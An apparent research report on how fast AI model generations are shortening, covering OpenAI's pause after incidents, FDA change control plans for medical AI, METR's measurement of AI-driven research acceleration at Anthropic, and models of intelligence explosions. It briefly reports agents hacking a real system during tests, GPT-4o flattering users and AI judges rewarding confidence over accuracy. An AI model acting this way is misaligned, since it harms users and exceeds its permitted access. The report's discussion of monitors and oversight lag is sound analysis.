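OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, less than four weeks after the new restrictions, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the restrictions delayed the release. The company did say that its new security standards had delayed its most advanced research.

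OpenAI paused part of its training without waiting for its rivals, which is some evidence that a company can slow down despite competition. But the pause was short and followed a serious public failure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. An agreement to do this would face the same substitution problem on a larger scale. A limit on one type of model could move computing to another, while a limit on total computing would also hold back safety research unless it exempted that work.

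### How far two incidents can be generalised

The two incidents show that stopping a failure can take a long time even when people are able to react fast enough. In both, people inside OpenAI had a warning before most of the harm occurred and chose to continue. They had days or weeks to reconsider, so more time alone might not have changed the outcome.

These two cases don't establish how often such failures happen. Both became public after people outside the company noticed something wrong. Faults that nobody notices won't be reported, and those that staff catch before release may never be, so the typical response could be faster or slower than in these cases. The longer delay in 2026 also doesn't mean that OpenAI was getting slower, because hundreds of millions of people could see ChatGPT's flattery, whereas few people were watching the internal test in which the agents were running.

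The incidents show how long a correction can take, but they are also a poor test of the claim that people can't keep up as cycles shrink. The March and April updates to GPT-4o were about a month apart, and the July break-in happened during testing, without a new release.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during tests. To compare response times across companies, researchers would need the same four dates for each incident and near miss: when it began, when staff noticed, when they decided to act and when the correction took effect.

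## Medical devices: rules that hold the update cycle open

OpenAI decided for itself how long to pause its training and when to resume. A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States could retrain its model every week, but it needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, before it releases a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

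### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model produces the same result for the same scan until its manufacturer installs a new version. An adaptive or continuously learning model changes with the data it processes in use, so its result for the same scan could change between March and April.

China doesn't allow adaptive learning in devices that doctors are using, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If a manufacturer retrains a model on new data and the model's performance changes by a statistically significant amount, the regulator has to review it again, apparently even if the performance improves.

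US rules allow for adaptive devices. But *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, reports that devices on the market generally stay locked after authorisation, so any authorised device that learns continuously from its patients would be an exception.

### What a maker settles in advance

Since December 2022, a US statute has allowed FDA to approve certain changes to a medical device before the maker has developed them. The maker describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a presentation by the agency's staff, explains the plan's three parts.

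1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks, so the maker can't choose them after seeing the results.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

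When a new version is ready, the maker checks whether the change is on the list, followed the protocol and met the pass marks. If so, the maker can release the version without another FDA review. If not, the ordinary rules apply, which usually means a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same test in the current guidance, from August 2025.

FDA's staff give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The maker could release a retrained version that is 20% faster and just as accurate without a new review. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug would need a new review, because that change isn't in the plan.

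The full guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), adds two safeguards. If a version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must commit to recording the failure and withholding the version. The maker should also compare each version with both the original device and the latest one. The comparison with the original would reveal a slow drift like the one described for Composer.

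A plan removes FDA's review between versions, but US quality rules still require the maker to review, approve and document each design change. The guidance also covers changes that software installs automatically and suggests that makers set fixed boundaries for them.

Plans are optional, and most makers don't have one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%, though this figure covers only one year. FDA issued 1,614 authorisations for AI devices between 1995 and June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

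### One device and its second version

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, checks CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Specialists weigh its result with other evidence before they decide whether to do invasive tests such as a biopsy. FDA took more than 18 months to authorise the first version, from June 2022 to January 2024 (FDA, 2024). Imvaria submitted its change control plan on 30 June 2025, and FDA cleared it 130 days later, on 7 November, according to the agency's database.

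In its clearance documents, FDA (2025) permits Imvaria to make three kinds of change: altering the model's architecture, training it on new data, and adding inputs such as age, sex and lung function alongside the scan. Each new version must perform no worse than the last, within a margin. A version for a different disease would need a new submission.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version developed under the plan. The paper dates the plan to the original authorisation, but FDA's records contradict this. Version 2 adds a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a deep breath). If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1. The team, which included Imvaria employees,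 ran both versions on the same 300 patients. FDA authorised the device only for scans with slices up to 3 millimetres thick, which 137 of the patients had.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients: IPF cases found, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| All patients: false alarms among 217 without IPF | 29 | 26 |
| Thin-slice scans: IPF cases found, out of 40 | 22 | 23 |
| Thin-slice scans: false alarms among 97 without IPF | 17 | 15 |

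These differences are small enough to be chance, but Imvaria only had to show that version 2 was unlikely to be 10 percentage points worse at either finding IPF or avoiding false alarms, not that it was better. Ten points corresponds to about eight of the 83 patients with IPF, a generous margin for software that finds fewer than half of them. Each version must also find more than 30% of IPF cases and leave more than 80% of other patients unflagged. These fixed minimums limit how much accuracy a series of versions could lose.

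The choice of patients is a bigger weakness. Using the same 300 patients makes the comparison between versions fair, but their scans date from 2005 to 2018. In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, its review of the first version, FDA warned that results might not hold for modern scanners and that diagnostic practice had changed. It required a further study after release. It also objected that the original trial had favoured the device by judging missed cases and false alarms against different standards. The plan nevertheless requires Imvaria to follow the statistical standards of the original clearance. Approval in advance can therefore carry the weaknesses of a first review into later versions.

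### The diagnosis takes longer than the review

For the patients in this test, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. FDA reviewed the plan in 130 days. Even without regulation, Imvaria would have to wait months to learn whether the software had been right about a typical patient. If it released a new version every week, it would release about 30 more before half of the first version's patients had a final diagnosis.

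Imvaria could train on feedback that arrives sooner, such as whether specialists agreed with the software. But the specialists see the software's report when they discuss the patient. If they accept a wrong report, Imvaria would train the next version on their wrong diagnosis as if it were independent confirmation. Training only on cases confirmed by biopsy would avoid some of these errors, but it would leave out patients who never had a biopsy.

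### The European rules and their new dates

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses this kind of feedback in high-risk systems that go on learning after release. It requires their makers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by disregarding an output or stopping the system. These powers give a doctor control over the decision cycle, but not necessarily any say over the next update.

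Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. As in the United States, changes that the maker defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. A maker could therefore write "periodic retraining on new scans" and not know whether the exemption covers it.

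Makers of medical devices don't have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, the starting date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

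Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Articles 14 and 15. Article 43 comes later in the chapter, but its exception has little practical use until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. For now, EU medical device law governs updates, and the independent bodies that certify devices oversee them.

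### When a locked model gets worse

A locked model can become less accurate when the patients it is used on change. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described a case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Covid-19 patients arrived, fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial infection, and the model raised too many false alarms. The hospital switched it off in April 2020.

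Slower drift is harder to see. In a 2017 study, Sharon Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to train models that predicted kidney injury, then tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but increasingly overestimated the risk itself. A doctor who treated everyone above a 20% predicted risk would have treated more and more people unnecessarily. The study used past records, so no patient's treatment depended on the models.

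A review of a few months does little harm when a model declines over nine years, but it does much more in a pandemic, when a hospital may need a replacement within weeks. The hospital can switch off a failing model without waiting for a regulator, as Michigan did, but then it has no model to use for its patients. A change control plan helps if it already covers the repair, since the maker can then retrain and test the model without a new submission. The guidance also allows the plan to specify measured drift as the trigger for retraining.

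Someone has to measure a model's drift before its maker can correct it. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because it isn't a reportable event. A hospital might therefore use a worsening model for years even though the maker has an approved plan for repairing it. In that case, most of the delay would come before anyone noticed the problem, and a faster review would hardly shorten it.

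Frequent updates add risk, because every release is another chance for a bad version to pass. Imvaria's statistical test has a 5% chance of accepting a version that is exactly 10 points worse. A maker that tested 52 such versions a year, each on new patients, would have a 93% chance of accepting at least one (1 − 0.95^52). Most updates wouldn't be that bad, but a maker that updates weekly still needs a stricter test than one that updates yearly, and therefore more patients with known diagnoses.

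### Changes that nobody can list

Generative AI, which can answer open-ended questions, fits this system less well. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such a device may change when its underlying model, prompts, guardrails or retrieval method changes. Another company often supplies the underlying model, so the device's maker may not be able to predict the next version, let alone describe it years ahead.

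FDA is considering assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge, safety and communication, and its maker would then show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The maker could repeat the tests after a change to the device. FDA is requesting comments on the discussion paper, which sets no policy.

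Repeating the tests would replace a list of permitted changes with a list of required results. Fibresolve's plan already relies partly on required results. Its list permits new training data, but nobody can say in advance what the model will learn from it, so the test has to catch a bad result. Testing works here because Fibresolve answers one narrow question that eventually has a known answer. A device that advises patients on any symptom could improve on every standard test and still get worse at something the tests leave out.

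The tests may also depend on AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers the case where developers use one AI model to judge another's answers and choose the next update. A judge that rates confident answers higher could select for confidence instead of accuracy, and would then give the new version a high score. The paper proposes a separate clinical evaluation. In its discussion paper, FDA asks for judges that are independent of the system but doesn't say what evidence a change chosen by such a judge would need.

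Statisticians are working on another approach, which would limit how often a changing system makes a serious mistake, however it changes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops the theory for an AI that judges one study after another while its method keeps changing. The AI can accept a finding, decline to accept it or pass the study to a human expert, and the theory guarantees a limit on how often it accepts a false finding. To apply this to a medical device, a regulator would need an equally clear definition of a mistake.

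FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit changes that nobody can predict. But patients' safety would then depend on how quickly someone notices a decline in a device's performance, and the current reporting system is poorly equipped to detect one.

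## How much AI has sped up AI research: the measurements of 2026

Unlike a medical device maker, which needs the FDA's permission for some new versions, an AI company can use one model to build the next without such permission. The time between model generations therefore depends mostly on how fast the company's researchers and their machines can work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this speed, and an outside organisation spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records.

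### The stages of building a model

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, it learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of the research consists of finding ways to improve one of these stages. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way to filter the documents, then writes the code, tests it on a small model and analyses the result. If the change helps, it goes into the main training run. Other staff build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, watch the runs for faults and write the software that will serve the finished model to users.

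Agents do some of this work much better than the rest. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's coding agents succeeded without human help. The table also includes figures from that report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

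| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication in general | 69% |
| Analysis in general | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and tests | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models | 25% |

An agent can write most of the code for a task that it couldn't finish alone, if an engineer splits the task up and rejects the bad drafts. The low figures for coding can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems. Tom's Hardware reports that on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model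 to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Agents do best on narrow tasks like this one, with a score that a computer can check.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), rates the automation of its AI research and development from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (no person involved). At level 4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at level 5. Anthropic derived these shares from Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company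 acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky. The index also does not measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped review the Hugging Face break-in, looked at the second of these. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, records of which staff were credited with progress, and Anthropic's spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 people. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

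The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year at the later rate brings roughly the same gain as two years at the earlier rate.

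After weighing this against METR's other evidence, most of the staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

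### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and say that they depended on the removed material. METR warns that the public therefore has to rely too much on its judgement for a matter this important. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to combine it.

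Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some force if acceleration is the danger, but accepting it lets the accelerating company decide what others may know about the acceleration.

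The result depends considerably on the unreleased models. An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and it rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, in April 2026, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

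The choice of October 2025 as the dividing line also affects the result. METR itself suspects that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make almost any later period look fast. Such estimates can also vary widely. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Mythos Preview, gives a doubling time of either 1.6 months or 0.7 months for the length of task that a model can complete, depending on which speedup estimate is used.

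The index also favours tasks that a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own caution that progress may not have sped up as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

A test by Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, gives some support to that caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. So models with similar index scores can differ a lot in practice, and a doubling on the index need not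 mean a doubling in useful research. However, Epoch compared the models at only one moment, so its test can't show whether they are improving more slowly at messy work than on the index.

METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the review ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

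Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the company's safeguards to what its models can do. One capability Anthropic added to the policy is causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with gains in how efficiently researchers use it. The 2025 wording set the threshold at double the average pace from 2018 to early 2024, or two years of progress in one year.

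In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident in this judgement than before, because models had begun to score so close to the maximum on its most concrete tests that the tests could not measure further gains (Benzinga, 2026).

METR also reviewed both the public and private versions of that risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

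Part of this disagreement comes from using different measures. By METR's central figures, Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as they did before, but its research runs only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. A company using the second number could honestly report that it had not doubled its speed. The policy also uses a different baseline, 2018 to early 2024, which barely overlaps with the period METR used. These differences can't explain the whole disagreement, because METR had seen the private version and still thought the public one gave too low an impression. McCandlish promised a further report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

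A threshold of this kind is meant to give warning before research becomes too fast to oversee. The company's published estimate in August was below the threshold. In November, outsiders estimated that the pace was about at the threshold, with a range wide enough that it could have been below or above it. Anyone who wants to act on such a threshold has to set it low enough to allow for months of delay and an error of that size.

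### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI has mostly published counts of activity. Its first report, in September, found that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) per human workday. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the people worked. The November report uses a slightly different measure, agent-workdays per researcher per day, which rose from 0.5 in May to 5.7 in October.

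Spending grew just as steeply.

| Agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

These numbers measure research inputs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science. Jellyfish found that an agent can run for hours while waiting for a build to finish, and a researcher running 16 agents may use only one of the results.

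Success rates come closer to measuring output. The estimated share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In the first report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task in its logs had succeeded, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Suppose that in March agents completed 40% of one kind of task and 6% of another, and researchers delegated equal numbers of each. The overall rate would be 23%. If researchers then stopped delegating the second kind, the rate would rise to 40% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the improvement, because OpenAI saw its researchers delegating longer and higher-level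 work as the year went on.

Agents also often needed human help to succeed. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An agent that needs one correction may still save most of a day's work, but someone who knows enough to correct it has to be available.

Other signs of faster work are less precise. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also told OpenAI that building an experimental tool now took one day instead of several.

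OpenAI's evidence on the speed of model improvement is much weaker than METR's. OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured across the field since late 2024. That would be an acceleration of only 17%, but the two indices use different benchmarks. A surge in agent use that began in the summer of 2026 would also barely change an average that starts in August 2025.

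### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report a far larger effect than METR measured. Their estimates have risen with each new model, although the groups and the questions differed.

| Model | Date | How much more productive staff felt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 times (median) or over 3 times (mean), among heavy users |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 times |
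| Mythos 5 | A few months before October 2026 | About 6 times |
| Most capable internal model | October 2026 | About 12 times |

The first row comes from wunan's discussion of the model's documentation in *Wunan's Shortform*, and the last two come from *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects to the fourfold figure in detail. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Anthropic would gladly give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely and guessed gains of about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, put the gain for research engineering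 at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. These are outsiders' guesses, and outsiders have also guessed too low. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

There is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Becker and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but there is no obvious reason why better tools would make people better at judging the time they save.

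An error of that size can't explain the whole gap, though. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their true gain would still be about eightfold, four times METR's estimate for the company.

Some of the rest probably comes from work that people do only because AI has made it easy. A researcher who has an agent draw fifty charts instead of five produces ten times as much but may learn very little more. Anthropic's engineers now each add about eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

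Even a true twelvefold gain for individuals would not necessarily speed up the company twelvefold. Experiments still take time on the available computers, and people still have to agree on what to do next. By the slowest-stage arithmetic given earlier, if AI made 55% of a process twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would run only about twice as fast. METR treated Anthropic's figures, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's improvement is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

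OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation a question that is harder to answer carelessly: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). Someone who believed in a twelvefold gain should be willing to give up eleven-twelfths of their team. The question was hypothetical, it was asked at a different company, and colleagues contribute ideas as well as hours. Still, the implied gain is far closer to METR's measurement than to the Slack polls.

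### Faster progress and shorter intervals

None of this shows that the time between model generations has shortened. If models improve twice as fast, a company could release improvements of the same size twice as often, or improvements twice as large at the same intervals. The dates of successive models suggest that companies have done some of both. The table leaves out smaller models and most minor updates.

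| Model | Date | What the date marks | Months since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Release | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Release | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Release | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Release | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Announcement | 2 |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 | End of training | Not comparable |
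| Anthropic's "Model 3" | August to September 2026 | End of training | About 1.5 |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | September to October 2026 | End of training | About 1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Release | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Release | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Release | 13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Release | 2.5 |

The time between Anthropic's releases of stronger models has shrunk a little, from three to four months between March 2024 and May 2025 to two to three months over the following year. The three internal models that METR's assessment refers to by codename seem to have followed one another even faster. But there are only three of them, their dates mark the end of training rather than release, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they are successive generations or variants trained side by side.

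How much OpenAI's release interval has shrunk depends on what counts as a generation. The interval between whole-numbered models fell from 29 months to 13, but OpenAI also released several intermediate models between GPT-5 and GPT-6, including at least three versions of GPT-5.6 between May and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and was a smaller step. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on one test of professional work, at a much lower cost, and 6.2 points higher on another.

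The clearest case of a larger step is Mythos Preview. It came two months after Claude Opus 4.6, a gap hardly shorter than the one between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor. But *Over eight months of progress in two* calculates from Mythos Preview's test scores that the length of task a model could complete half the time had risen from about 12 hours of human work to about 87, which is almost three doublings.

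The interval between releases can also be shorter than the generation cycle, because companies work on several models at once. If each model takes nine months to build and a company starts a new one every three months, models will come out three months apart. But only finished models can help start a new one, so a model built with another's help from the start will come out at least nine months after the model that helped. Agents can shorten this delay by joining partway through, which is how a model finished in July could have helped with one finished in September.

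Larger steps between models give a safety team more to examine in the same time. The team's old tests may also saturate, as Anthropic's have begun to, in which case it has to write new ones before it can start. With shorter intervals between models, the team may not finish checking one before the next arrives. METR's assessment, for example, took eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished training two more models in roughly that time.

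### Decisions that people still make

Pistillo and colleagues found that people still set the direction of research and decide on major training runs and releases. OpenAI says people also judge which ideas and results to pursue. When it sorted its agents' text by research phase, high-level planning made up a minimal share. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

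Most of the important ideas have also come from people so far. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its latest models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, eleven weeks later, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. Such recollections are subjective, and researchers may be slow to credit a program, but the same pretraining group answered the same question about both models.

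The researchers also think they are still better than agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code and data. One had no confidence that this advantage in ideas would last long.

People have largely handed over the approval of individual actions to software. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitoring program checked every action before it took effect. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the program blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day.

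Researchers increasingly base the decisions still left to them on information that agents prepare, much as programmers rely on a coding agent's report of its own work. OpenAI's staff report that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Using a second model as the reviewer is also a problem, because the models in Epoch's test struggled to identify the key findings of a piece of research and preferred their own output to better work by people.

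People also decide how to use the time that AI saves. At OpenAI, recorded human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area. At Anthropic, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the share that AI agents used. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

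A company could also use the gain to do more checking while keeping its earlier pace. In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic finished training Model 4 that month or the next. It had said in June that it would slow down only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same.

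## How short the cycle between model generations could become

Suppose a company takes four months to build a model, and each model speeds up the work enough that the next cycle takes 80% as long. The cycles last 4 months, then 3.2, then 2.56 and so on. Any number of these cycles would fit within 20 months (4 ÷ (1 − 0.8)).

The result changes if training and testing a model always take at least one month. The first seven cycles are unaffected and take 15.8 months in all. The eighth would have lasted 0.84 months, so it and every later cycle take one month instead. By month 20 the company has built 11 generations, and it then continues at 12 a year.

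The dispute is about whether each cycle will be shorter than the last and how short a cycle can get. Overseers could run out of time well before cycles reach that limit. A safety team that needs six weeks to examine each model would fall behind in the sixth cycle of this example.

### What a minimum interval prevents

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of each cycle the generation time. It proves that AI capability can pass every finite level by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability never levels off. Larger gains per generation can't compensate for an infinite total, which can occur even when the cycles shrink towards zero. For example, if they last one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total eventually exceeds any number of years.

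In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that would meet both conditions. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. According to the 2026 paper, real cycles are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The paper describes a plausible course in which growth speeds up while cycles shorten, continues at a fast but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and levels off when improvements run out.

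A minimum interval between generations offers only limited protection, because each generation can still bring a larger gain than the last. Suppose a model has a capability score of 2, and each generation adds the square of the current score. The score rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806 in three cycles, even if the cycles never get shorter. The paper also notes that AI that merely made research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year.

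### Whether each cycle gets shorter

Better AI does research faster, which shortens the next cycle, but the remaining ideas get harder to find, which lengthens it. Economists describe this contest with a formula for A, the efficiency of AI software (how much work it does with a given amount of computing):

rate of change of A = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. λ (at most 1) is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, C, then L = C · A, and the formula becomes:

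rate of change of A = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Progress accelerates if the exponent of A is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

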